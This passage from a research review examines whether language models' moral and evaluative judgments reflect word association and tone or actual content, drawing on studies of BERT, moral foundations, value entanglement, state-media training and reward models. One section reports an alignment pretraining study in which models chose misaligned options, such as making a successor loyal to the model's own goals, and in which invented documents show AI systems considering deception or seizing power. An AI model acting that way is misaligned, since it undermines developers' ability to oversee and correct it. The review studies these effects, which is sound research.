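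"Ease" would again be a useful check. If the word had a negative RPAM score but the model still rated a drug more favourably for easing something, the meaning of the phrase would explain the rating better than the word's association would.

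## Are a model's moral judgments more than positive and negative association?

A model's moral judgments are probably more than positive and negative association, at least in the strongest models. A recent Claude model rated an honest act well above a dishonest one in two stories that it judged equally pleasant. Smaller models internally distinguish several kinds of wrong, which a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant would not allow. But tone sways some models, and the early studies that inferred moral choices from word associations never separated tone from moral content.

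None of the studies below tested a word like "cause". They are still relevant because a verb's collocates would most plausibly affect a model's moral judgments through the model's general sensitivity to pleasant and unpleasant tone.

### Moral scores from word associations

In 2019, Jentzsch and colleagues argued that a program can learn right and wrong from ordinary text without any moral instruction. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, restated the method and extended it from single verbs to phrases. It uses a sentence encoder, a program that turns a whole sentence into one embedding. To score an action, the researchers compare the embedding of a question, such as "Should I kill?", with the embeddings of "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not":

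bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

If the question has a similarity of 0.60 to the "yes" answer and 0.68 to the "no" answer, the score is −0.08, and the action counts as wrong. The formula is the one WEAT uses to score a single word, except that a question replaces the word and one answer replaces each word list.

The score depends on how the researcher words the question. Schramowski and colleagues note that "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" can give different answers for the same action, so they average over ten pairs of questions and answers. Averaging makes the score steadier, but it obscures the difference in meaning between the two questions. For example, sleeping until noon is okay, but few people would recommend it.

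A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the moral score measures. To check the score, Schramowski and colleagues gave about 20,000 verbs single-word WEAT scores and kept the 50 highest and the 50 lowest. The moral scores of these verbs correlated strongly with their WEAT scores. The researchers took this as a sign that text contains widely shared moral values, but the same correlation would be equally expected if the moral score were just another measure of pleasantness.

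Scoring verbs alone is not enough to judge actions, because "kill" is terrible with "people" as its object and harmless with "time". A static embedding has to give "kill" the same score in both phrases. The sentence encoder got both right, so it does more than score the verb. However, "kill time" is a set phrase that appears in its own typical contexts, and an association with the whole phrase would give the same result.

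### A moral direction in BERT

Later work looked inside the language model itself, where a list of numbers represents each sentence. This list can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how far the sentence lies along that direction.

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for a moral direction in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They used a chosen set of good, neutral and bad verbs to form questions such as "Should I lie?", and found the direction along which the questions' embeddings differed most. They then scored other actions by their position along this direction and compared the scores with people's answers to 117 questions.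 The correlation was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people online.

In these examples, a human score of 1 means that everyone answered yes to "Should I…?" and −1 means that everyone answered no.

| Action | BERT | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
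| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The direction handles "killing time" well, but it rates killing time above helping old people, and it rates eating meat about the same as stealing. Mistakes like these are easy to miss when the overall correlation is high, because putting the clearly good and clearly bad actions on the right sides is enough to make it high.

The choice of verbs also matters. The method finds whatever varies most among the verbs it is given, and verbs such as "love", "help", "steal" and "lie" differ mainly in how good or bad they are. When Schramowski and colleagues used randomly chosen verbs, the results correlated at most moderately with people's answers, and sometimes not at all.

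They also tested the direction on 966 pairs of sentences that differ by a few words. In one pair, the first sentence has someone hiding during a game of hide and seek, and the second has someone hiding from a partner who is angry about being cheated on. The direction identified the morally better sentence in 84% of the pairs, so it responds to more than the verb. But a game is also more pleasant than a betrayal, and the study did not control for tone.

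### What a direction or a probe can show

There are two other common ways to find a direction. One is to subtract averages:

direction = average state for moral sentences − average state for comparison sentences

The other is to train a probe, as Tang and colleagues did, and use its weights as the direction.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from a model, but not that the model uses it. For example, BERT's moral score for harming animals was about as low as the scale allows. But when the researchers had it fill the blank in "Harming animals is a ___ behaviour", its top choices, excluding "common", were "social", "natural" and "human".

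A probe may also detect the wrong property. If every immoral sentence in its training set is unpleasant and every comparison sentence is neutral, a probe can reach perfect accuracy by detecting unpleasantness. To rule this out, researchers need sentences whose tone doesn't match their morality, such as pleasant descriptions of immoral acts. Testing whether the model uses the property a probe detects requires an intervention, in which researchers change the model's internal state and see whether its answers change.

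### Several kinds of wrong

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each foundation in the internal states of seven base models and their post-trained versions. They wrote or collected about 200 scenarios per foundation. To find a foundation's direction, they averaged a model's internal states over that foundation's scenarios and subtracted the average for the other foundations, or for breaches of mere convention. Because the comparison scenarios are also about breaking norms, a simple difference in pleasantness should largely cancel out.

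They then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All five directions separated the relevant posts from comparison text in all seven base models, so the distinctions form in pretraining. Post-training strengthened some and weakened others. The separation was sometimes slight: in the weakest cases, a relevant post outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also reported results from whichever layer of each model separated the posts best, which makes the separation look stronger.

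Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding them to the models' internal states while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers on that foundation shifted steadily as the added amount grew. This is better evidence than a probe provides, but it shows only that adding the direction changes a model's answers. The model might not rely on that direction without the intervention.

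A single scale from good to bad cannot account for five separate directions, but subject matter might partly account for them. For example, scenarios about authority are likely to mention bosses and teachers, so the "authority" direction may partly track who appears in the text rather than what is wrong with how they are treated.

### What the moral directions share

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures how much such directions have in common. It covers three base models from the OLMo family and six foundations, with liberty as the sixth. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences on similar topics.

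In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the six moral directions was 0.26. For six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, it was 0.013. If each moral direction consists of a part common to all six and a part of its own, a cosine of 0.26 means the common part makes up about 26% of its squared length. The similarity depends on the method used to find the directions. At the model's first layer, subtracting averages gave 0.41 and probes gave 0.22.

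The common part could be morality or emotional tone. The comparison with non-moral concepts doesn't settle which, because it measures how similar those concepts are to each other. There is no reason to expect tense and topic to share an emotional tone, whereas moral sentences of every kind tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study lacks a control set of pleasant and unpleasant sentences with no moral content.

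Psychologists expect care, fairness and liberty to form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The models showed no sign of this grouping. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which clustered together in 10 of 16 layers. But six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10. A weak version of the expected grouping may still exist.

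Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects the statistics of the training text. Care and sanctity are both about protecting something, so they may appear in similar contexts. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not check it against counts from OLMo's published training data. The timing is consistent with it, though many other abilities develop at the same stage. The similarity between the directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.31 by step 2,000, about when Yahia and colleagues first saw OLMo 2's stereotype preferences follow co-occurrence counts.

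The same study included dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of a typical dilemma's direction came from its two foundations, compared with 4% from unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself. Some of it probably reflects writing style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were plain statements.

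### Do models confuse a good deed with a good sentence?

People call deeds, sentences and watches "good" without confusing morality, grammar and price. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models also keep these kinds of value separate. If a model distinguished only between good and bad in general, its moral judgment of an act should affect its judgments of grammar and price.

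The test sentences described 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medication. The grammar test used four versions of each sentence, with increasing numbers of errors. The price test kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four prices. In the kidney sentence, for example, the narrator notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a Patek Philippe in another. Each test had 68 sentences, and the morality of the act was unrelated to the number of errors or the price. People's ratings of grammar and morality correlated at only 0.05.

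When about thirty models rated the same sentences from −10 to 10, moral ratings correlated significantly with grammar ratings in 11 models and with price ratings in 19. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.8 for grammar, but gave 9.3 to one about paying for clean water in villages. Bad grammar and cheap watches barely affected moral ratings, so the influence ran almost entirely one way. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no significant correlation between moral ratings and either grammar or price ratings.

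The price result may partly be due to ambiguous wording. The models had to rate each sentence's economic value, from near $0 to over $1,000,000. This could be read as the value of the act, and clean water for several villages is worth more than a watch. When Cho and colleagues added a definition specifying the market price of the object, the correlation stayed significant in only 5 of the 19 models. In OLMo 3.1 it fell from 0.89 to 0.01. The grammar result was more robust, and 6 of 11 models still showed the effect after a definition of grammaticality was added. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the grammar effect in all 11 models and the price effect in 15 of the 19.

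### Is it morality or just tone?

Tone and morality were impossible to separate in the original sentences because Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the two correlated at 1.00. Cho and colleagues therefore wrote two new sets of sentences about morally neutral events, from a hot bath on a cold day to a dead rat behind a cupboard. They added the same kinds of errors and objects as before, and correlated each model's ratings of pleasantness with its ratings of grammar or price.

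The researchers ran this analysis on the models that had shown the moral effect, which gave 30 combinations of model and set. The average correlation was 0.28 for pleasantness and 0.48 for morality. For grammar, the averages were 0.18 for pleasantness and 0.37 for morality, and for price they were roughly 0.32 and 0.54. Pleasantness had the weaker correlation in 27 of the 30 combinations.

The averages hide large differences between models. On grammar, pleasantness had a significant effect in only one of the 11 models. On price, its effect was significant in eight of the 19 models, and in three of those eight it was stronger than the effect of morality. Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.85 for pleasantness and 0.73 for morality. Cho and colleagues conclude that tone may contribute to the price effect in some models but does not explain the confusion in general.

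That conclusion seems right, but the gap between 0.28 and 0.48 probably overstates the difference. The researchers chose these models because their moral correlations were significant, which favours high moral correlations. The neutral scenes may also be milder. A hot bath is less moving than a rescue from a burning building, and a narrower range of tone tends to weaken the correlation even if tone is all that matters.

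A second control avoids the problem of mild scenes by pairing good acts with bad luck and bad acts with good luck. In one story, a stallholder sells almost nothing all morning but runs after an old man who has overpaid. In another, the stallholder sells out by noon and keeps the old man's extra money. These pairings lowered the correlation between tone and morality to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set.

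The researchers tried these stories on Qwen2.5 7B. Morality still correlated with grammar at 0.38, or 0.30 after adjusting for tone. For price, the figures were 0.45 and 0.46. This is the most direct evidence that moral content has its own effect, but it comes from a single model, and Claude supplied the tone ratings. It is also hard to reconcile with the same model's 0.85 for pleasantness and price in the neutral scenes. Perhaps Qwen relies on tone when a scene has no moral content.

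### Where the confusion comes from

Cho and colleagues also tested whether rarity could explain the link between morality and grammar, since immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences might both be unusual in text. In Qwen2.5 7B, the link remained after they adjusted for the probability the model assigned to each sentence.

Researchers found overlapping directions for moral, grammatical and economic value inside language models, including base models, so pretraining alone can produce the overlap. They suggest that it arises because people use the word "good" for all three, which would make it a second-order association. They have not tested this explanation by changing the training text.

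Reversing the moral direction inside Qwen2.5 7B while the model rated prices raised the correlation between its ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Reversing it also improved grammar ratings, so moral information was interfering with both tasks.

It is puzzling that reversing the moral direction worked when deleting it did not work reliably. If a price rating were the sum of price and morality, reversing the moral part should make the model overvalue objects in immoral scenes, which would be no more accurate than before. Reversal may work because the model stores the same information in several places, so that reversing one copy roughly cancels the others.

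### Moral words in six languages

If a model's verdicts depended on a fixed good or bad association for each kind of moral word, the same kinds of words should predict similar verdicts from one language to the next. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models moral scenarios in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used a word list to score how strongly each scenario's wording signalled each moral foundation, then checked which scores predicted that a model would call the action permissible.

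The patterns differed between languages and sometimes reversed. In translated scenarios, fairness words were associated with "permissible" in English and "not permissible" in Spanish, while authority words showed the opposite pattern. Words about care predicted "permissible" in four of the six languages. The researchers also used a separate set of dilemmas that people had written and judged in each language, this time with people's own moral values as the predictors. Care did not predict the models' choices in any of the languages.

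These correlations are across different scenarios. Farid and colleagues did not reword a scenario and measure the change, so the results don't show that the moral words shifted the verdicts. A scenario with many authority words is usually about authority, and the model may be judging the situation rather than the words. They also translated the word list from English, and translation errors could create differences between languages. The scores measure which foundation a word relates to rather than how pleasant it is, so the study provides little evidence about tone.

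They also traced the answers of one model, OLMo 2, back to its training data and found that only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched the data word for word. This is good evidence that the model was not copying moral verdicts, but it doesn't rule against association, which would not produce long matches.

### How much could association explain?

No study has measured what share of a model's moral judgment comes from pleasant and unpleasant association, but the results suggest some rough limits.

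Tone could account for a very large share of a model's moral judgments about short, clear-cut actions. BERT's moral score explained about 61% of the variation in people's answers (a correlation of 0.78, squared), and tone might account for all of that. Killing, for example, is both wrong and unpleasant to read about, so a model that follows tone and a model that understands morality would give the same verdict on it.

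Tone accounts for less of the variation in Claude Opus 4.8's moral ratings when tone and morality point in different directions. In the mixed stories, it accounted for between 32% and 45% (the squares of correlations of 0.57 and 0.67). Claude rated examples of the honest and dishonest stallholder stories equally pleasant, at 5.0, but gave the honest one 7.0 for morality and the dishonest one 2.8. Even the 32% to 45% may not be an effect of tone, because the researchers could not fully separate tone from morality when they wrote the stories.

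Squaring the average correlations for the leakage into grammar and price gives about 8% of the variation for pleasantness and 23% for morality. By that crude comparison, tone could explain around a third of the effect in the affected models. This estimate applies only to the confusion between values, not to moral judgment itself.

Semantic prosody should account for much less than any of these figures, because they concern the tone of a whole scene and one verb adds little to that tone. Researchers could estimate prosody's share by swapping "caused" and "produced" in stories like the stallholder's, where they have already balanced the tone of good and bad acts.

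## Does changing the corpus change a model's evaluations?

Changing the training text can change both a word's association scores and a language model's answers. But in the experiments on language models, researchers changed both the text's claims and which words appear together, so the results don't show that the second change alone can alter a model's judgments.

A correlation between text and evaluation doesn't show that the text shaped the evaluation, because the influence can run the other way or something else can shape both. In *Emotional Words, Emotional Contexts*, Dong, Mak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between a word's valence and that of its surroundings in 103,541 stories by children. Pleasant surroundings may make a word seem pleasant, but children may also choose pleasant words for pleasant stories. The same doubt applies to the correlations described earlier between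 co-occurrence and models' stereotypes.

In an intervention, researchers train one model on the original text and another on altered text, and keep everything else the same. If the two models differ more than repeated runs on the same text do, the alteration caused the difference. But if the altered text differs in claims, tone and vocabulary at once, any of them could be the cause.

### Removing newspaper articles

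Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, measured how much each document in a corpus contributes to a WEAT score:

contribution = score with the document − score without it

They worked mainly with GloVe, which starts by counting how often words occur near each other. The table of counts for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so removing an article means subtracting its table. Retraining the embeddings once for each of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles would take far too long, so they estimated the result:

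new embedding ≈ old embedding − H⁻¹ × g

Here g measures how removing the article changes the pull on a word's embedding, and H measures how firmly the word's other co-occurrences hold it in place. The shortcut assumes the numbers for neighbouring words stay fixed, so the program can update each affected word separately.

Brunet and colleagues checked these estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining the embeddings several times. The estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual scores. Removing the articles changed the score significantly for 38 of the 40 sets chosen for their predicted influence, compared with 2 of the 36 random sets.

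In the newspaper corpus, science words were closer to male words and arts words to female ones, with an effect size of 1.14. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed this association. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to it, about 0.7% of the corpus, also lowered the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had chosen those articles using GloVe. The estimates were just as accurate for a test comparing the pleasantness of musical instruments and weapons.

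GloVe's only input is a table of how often words occur near each other, so an article's claims can affect the embeddings only through those counts. A list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men, strengthened the link between men and science. A Long Island events guide did too, even though it mentioned an astronomy event run by a group called Woman in Science. Co-occurrence alone can therefore change an association score, sometimes against the apparent meaning of the text.

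Direct co-occurrence with the test words poorly predicted which articles were influential. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the listed science or arts words, only synonyms. In a smaller Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten articles ranked most influential by PMI lowered the score by 4%, while removing the ten ranked highest by Brunet and colleagues' method lowered it by 40%.

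The reversal partly reflects a weakness of WEAT. Removing articles moved rare words such as "hers" and "astronomy" the most, and each list had only eight words, so a few articles could change the score. A word as common as "cause" should be much harder to move. An embedding also makes no judgments, and the earlier studies of applications showed that its association scores often fail to predict what a program using it does.

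### Training a model on scripted news

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested whether training text can change a model's answers. Chinese newspapers print some articles from scripts that the central government supplies. The researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2, in its 13-billion-parameter version, on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

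- scripted news
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- random web pages of similar length, excluding any that closely resembled state-coordinated text

The researchers saved each model at intervals up to 64,000 training examples and gave every saved version the same short post-training in English. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of a model that had received only the post-training.

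After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave an answer more favourable to China's government than the original model's on almost 80% of 144 questions asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no change. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes. The model trained on unscripted news called China's system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

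The 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. However, scripted news also had the largest effect when GPT-4o judged each answer separately, and the main findings held in a repeat with Llama 3.1. The size of the effect in ordinary pretraining is less clear. The Chinese text came last in the model's pretraining, and later text probably has more influence. To save computing power, the researchers also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

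In the other five studies, Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same influence without changing any training text. For study 1, they searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models.

| Study | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with about 620,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected | 1.64% of the documents, or 3.1 million, shared substantial wording with the articles; for topics about political leaders and institutions, the share was 3.3% to 24.0% |
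| 2 | Commercial models' completions of distinctive 20-word phrases with the originals | The models nearly reproduced 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as many as for common web phrases |
| 4 | Answers to the same questions in Chinese and English | People found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, against 52.8% for questions on other subjects; with AI judges, the figures for four models ran from 68.8% to 88.2% |
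| 5 | Answers in both languages to 952 real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party | All four models were more favourable in Chinese |
| 6 | Answers to 4,941 questions about 37 countries, in each country's main language and in English | Answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free; in the freest countries there was little difference or a slight one in the opposite direction |

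These results fit the researchers' explanation, but none of them rules out others. In the training experiment, even random Chinese web pages made the answers more favourable, so some of the gap between languages may come from unscripted writing. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result could have other explanations and base their case on all six studies together. They also repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with the newest models at the time of publication.

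### Adding stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the text from the start of pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more of selected material. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other web text. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

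The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals. Choosing its own goals counts as misaligned. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without them |
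|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are from before post-training. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the first and third models had almost no preference on the questions with matching documents. The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples did harm, especially since scores on the other questions did not rise. Each recipe also had only one training run, so chance could explain the six-point gap.

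Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall to 9%. The corpus contained, on average, about 2,800 documents per question in which an AI system chose the good option in a similar situation and explained why, which is close to giving the model the answers. But the score fell just as clearly on questions with no such documents, so the model had learned something more general.

All four models then received the same post-training. When the prompt also asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

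The accounts still had an effect when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training. The final model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the accounts were present throughout.

### Content or company?

A sentence's content is what it claims about something, and a word's company is the other words that appear near it. "The government brought peace and prosperity" praises the government and also puts "government" near pleasant words. Scripted news and stories about well-behaved AI probably do both repeatedly, so either content or company could cause the change in a model's answers.

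The unscripted news in Waight and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a control. Like the scripted news, it was Chinese, came from state-controlled media, and covered broadly similar topics. But the topic categories were as broad as "local politics", so two matched articles could describe different events and make different claims. When the model trained on scripted news generated text describing China as a democratic country, the text referred to "people's democracy". This looks more like a claim learned from the articles than a general positive association with the word "China".

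Scripted news had much less effect on answers about other countries, so it did not simply make the model more positive about everything. But the effect could still come from either pleasant claims about China or pleasant words near its name, since both would mainly affect answers about China.

Tice and colleagues' stories provide a better clue. They suggest that what a text says about AI affects a model more than the words that appear near "AI" do. The good and bad stories covered the same kinds of situation, and in many of the good ones the AI system considers deceiving people or seizing power and decides against it. Words for AI should therefore appear near words such as "deceive" in both sets. Yet the model trained on the good stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 51% for the model trained on the bad ones. If nearby words were the main influence, a smaller gap would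 be more likely.

The good documents might still contain many more words such as "trust" and "honest". Tice and colleagues have released the documents, so anyone could calculate the collocate valence of "AI" in each set. If the two values were close, the words near "AI" could explain very little of the gap.

Experiments on people have the same problem. Dong, Mak and colleagues (2024), in *Learning new words via reading*, gave 76 adults 30 invented adjectives in short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant stories. The participants then wrote an English word that matched each adjective's meaning. On a scale from 1 to 9, these words had an average valence of 5.98 after pleasant stories, 5.62 after neutral ones and 4.89 after unpleasant ones.

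In one unpleasant story, the narrator has a "plarous argument" with a friend whose "plarous words" hurt. Readers may have guessed a meaning such as "nasty", as with the "plurk" passages. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that in one of their tasks they could not tell whether participants had learned meaning, valence or both.

### An experiment that would separate them

Nobody seems to have trained a language model on text that varies the words around a term while keeping the claims about it neutral. Mun and colleagues wrote stories about invented categories, but they varied how a rule was stated and qualified. Yahia and colleagues compared data recipes that differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of surrounding words.

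Researchers could start with about 40 invented nouns and give each an ordinary meaning. Suppose a "velm" is a kind of rope. Every version of the training text would include the same few sentences explaining this. The remaining sentences about velms would follow one of two patterns:

| Sentence | Nearby words | Claim about the velm |
|---|---|---|
| "The clerk tied up the wedding files with a velm" | Pleasant | Neutral |
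| "The clerk tied up the murder files with a velm" | Unpleasant | Neutral |
| "The velm kept the children away from the picnic" | Pleasant | Unfavourable |
| "The velm kept the children away from the poison" | Unpleasant | Favourable |

The file sentences test only the effect of the words near "velms." In the sentences about children, the nearby words conflict with what the sentence says about velms, as they do with "ease" in ordinary English. Before training, people who don't know the study's purpose should read all the sentences and judge whether each one makes velms seem good or bad. The researchers would drop any file sentence that these readers think does either.

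Invented words can have positive or negative associations. *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary* (2022) cites earlier evidence that some speech sounds are linked to valence, and *Valence without meaning* reports that people judge invented words by patterns they know from real ones. A language model may do something similar with the pieces it splits a word into. The researchers should therefore make four versions of the training text and rotate the words, so that "velm" appears with weddings in one version, murders in another, and so on. Any effect of its spelling would then cancel out.

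The sentences should vary widely, since repeating a few of them might teach the model a fixed phrase. Mixing them into ordinary text would keep them from all coming at the end of training. At 1,000 sentences per word and about 20 tokens per sentence, the 40 words would need about 800,000 tokens. Waight and colleagues trained each of their models on up to 33 million tokens, so even several runs of each version should be feasible.

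The researchers would first use a test such as RPAM to check whether the model associates "velm" with pleasant or unpleasant words. They would then ask for a judgment about something else, in a sentence without any of the training collocates:

The school bought 200 velms. Overall, the purchase was

They would score the answer with J, the measure from the synonym experiment proposed earlier. A longer version would give the price of the velms, how much weight they held and how long they lasted. The file sentences could produce four main patterns:

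| Does the model associate the word with its company? | Does the short judgment change? | Does the detailed judgment change? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The model did not learn the pattern, so the test of judgments is uninformative |
| Yes | No | No | A model can learn a word's company without judging by it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model uses the word as a clue when it has few facts |
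| Yes | Yes | Yes | Company alone can bias a judgment even when the facts are available |

As in the synonym experiment, a nonsignificant effect is not enough to conclude "no"; the effect should be shown to be too small to matter. If the judgments changed but the association test found nothing, the most likely problem would be the test.

The third pattern would not necessarily be a mistake, for the same reason that a reader can sensibly treat "causes" as a clue.

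The sentences about children would show how the two influences compare. A simple model of the score is

J = a + b × company + c × content

where company and content are each +1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for neutral. Suppose words from the wedding files score 0.10 higher than words from the murder files. Then 2b is 0.10, and b is 0.05. Suppose also that words from the poison sentences score 0.70 higher than words from the picnic sentences. Because company and content pull in opposite directions there, 2(c − b) is 0.70, which makes c 0.40. In this example content has eight times the influence of company. If the picnic words scored higher instead, company would be the stronger influence, and the model would be judging a useful rope by the dangers it guards against.

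Some invented verbs should be included with the nouns, because the best-known examples of semantic prosody are verbs. "To norb" could mean to take place on a Tuesday. "The wedding norbed" and "the funeral norbed" would then give the verb pleasant or unpleasant subjects without changing its meaning, much as "set in" takes subjects like "rot" and "despair".

A positive result would show that the words around a term can change a model's judgments, but not that they do so for "cause". "Velm" would appear in only about a thousand training sentences, whereas "cause" appears millions of times in every kind of text. Brunet and colleagues' finding about rare words is a reason to expect a larger effect for "velm" than for "cause".

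To test "cause" itself, researchers could swap near-synonyms throughout a training corpus, changing "smoking causes cancer" to "smoking produces cancer" and "exercise produces benefits" to "exercise causes benefits". The claims would stay almost the same, but the unpleasant words would now appear near "produce" instead of "cause". Researchers would then pretrain one small model on the original text and another on the altered text, with several runs of each, and have both evaluate the same reports containing "caused" or "produced". The difference between the two verbs should reverse in the second model if it comes from the words around them, and stay about the same if it comes from the claims in the text.

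## Does later training remove the associations?

Later training weakens some associations but often leaves part of them. Reward models can keep a leaning from pretraining even after training on tens of thousands of human comparisons, and training a model to reject stereotypes openly can leave it more biased in indirect tests. Nobody seems to have tracked a word with semantic prosody, such as "cause", through post-training, so the evidence comes from openly positive words, stereotypes and political opinions.

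### Scoring every possible answer

Reward models built on Gemma and Llama favour different words. Christian and colleagues studied this with exhaustive token search. They gave each reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which produced a complete ranking of one-token answers.

For their main comparison, they scored words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled. Its agency words are about individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and its communion words are about relationships ("love", "family"). They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

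When asked about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. These differences reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing. The effect sizes were moderate (0.40 to 0.43).

The preference is relative, since both model families ranked more communion words than agency words at the top. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

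Model size could explain part of this difference, because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same difference between models of similar size, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. It appeared in the probabilities these models gave to 82 nouns both before and after post-training, so it begins in pretraining.

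### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models by working out what reward would turn one into the other. When developers train an assistant with a reward model, they push it towards high-scoring answers but penalise it for moving far from its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives answer y a probability of p(y), and the reward model gives it a score of r(y). The best new probability is then

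q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [q(y) / p(y)] + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The formula therefore gives an implicit reward for any two models, which is the reward that would turn the first into the second through training. Christian and colleagues used Gemma as p and Llama as q. Llama was not trained from Gemma, but the formula still describes how their answers differ.

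Very unlikely tokens cause a problem. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 20%. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. A meaningless token with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in Gemma and 10⁻¹² in Llama would get 18.4, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the token's average probability in the two models:

score(y) = ½ [p(y) + q(y)] × [log q(y) − log p(y)]

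This mixture-weighted score is 0.17 for "Freedom" and nearly zero for the meaningless token. To test the score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

In the real comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting symbol scored lower. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap usually grew with model size. Some high-scoring tokens were fragments such as "Un" and "Har", which could begin several words, so a one-token score doesn't always identify the full answer.

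### How much preference data does it take?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two small assistants, using the same data and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and then stabilised without closing.

The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered. It took about 100,000 comparisons to offset the gap between Llama and Gemma. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and the largest dataset did not close its gap with the others.

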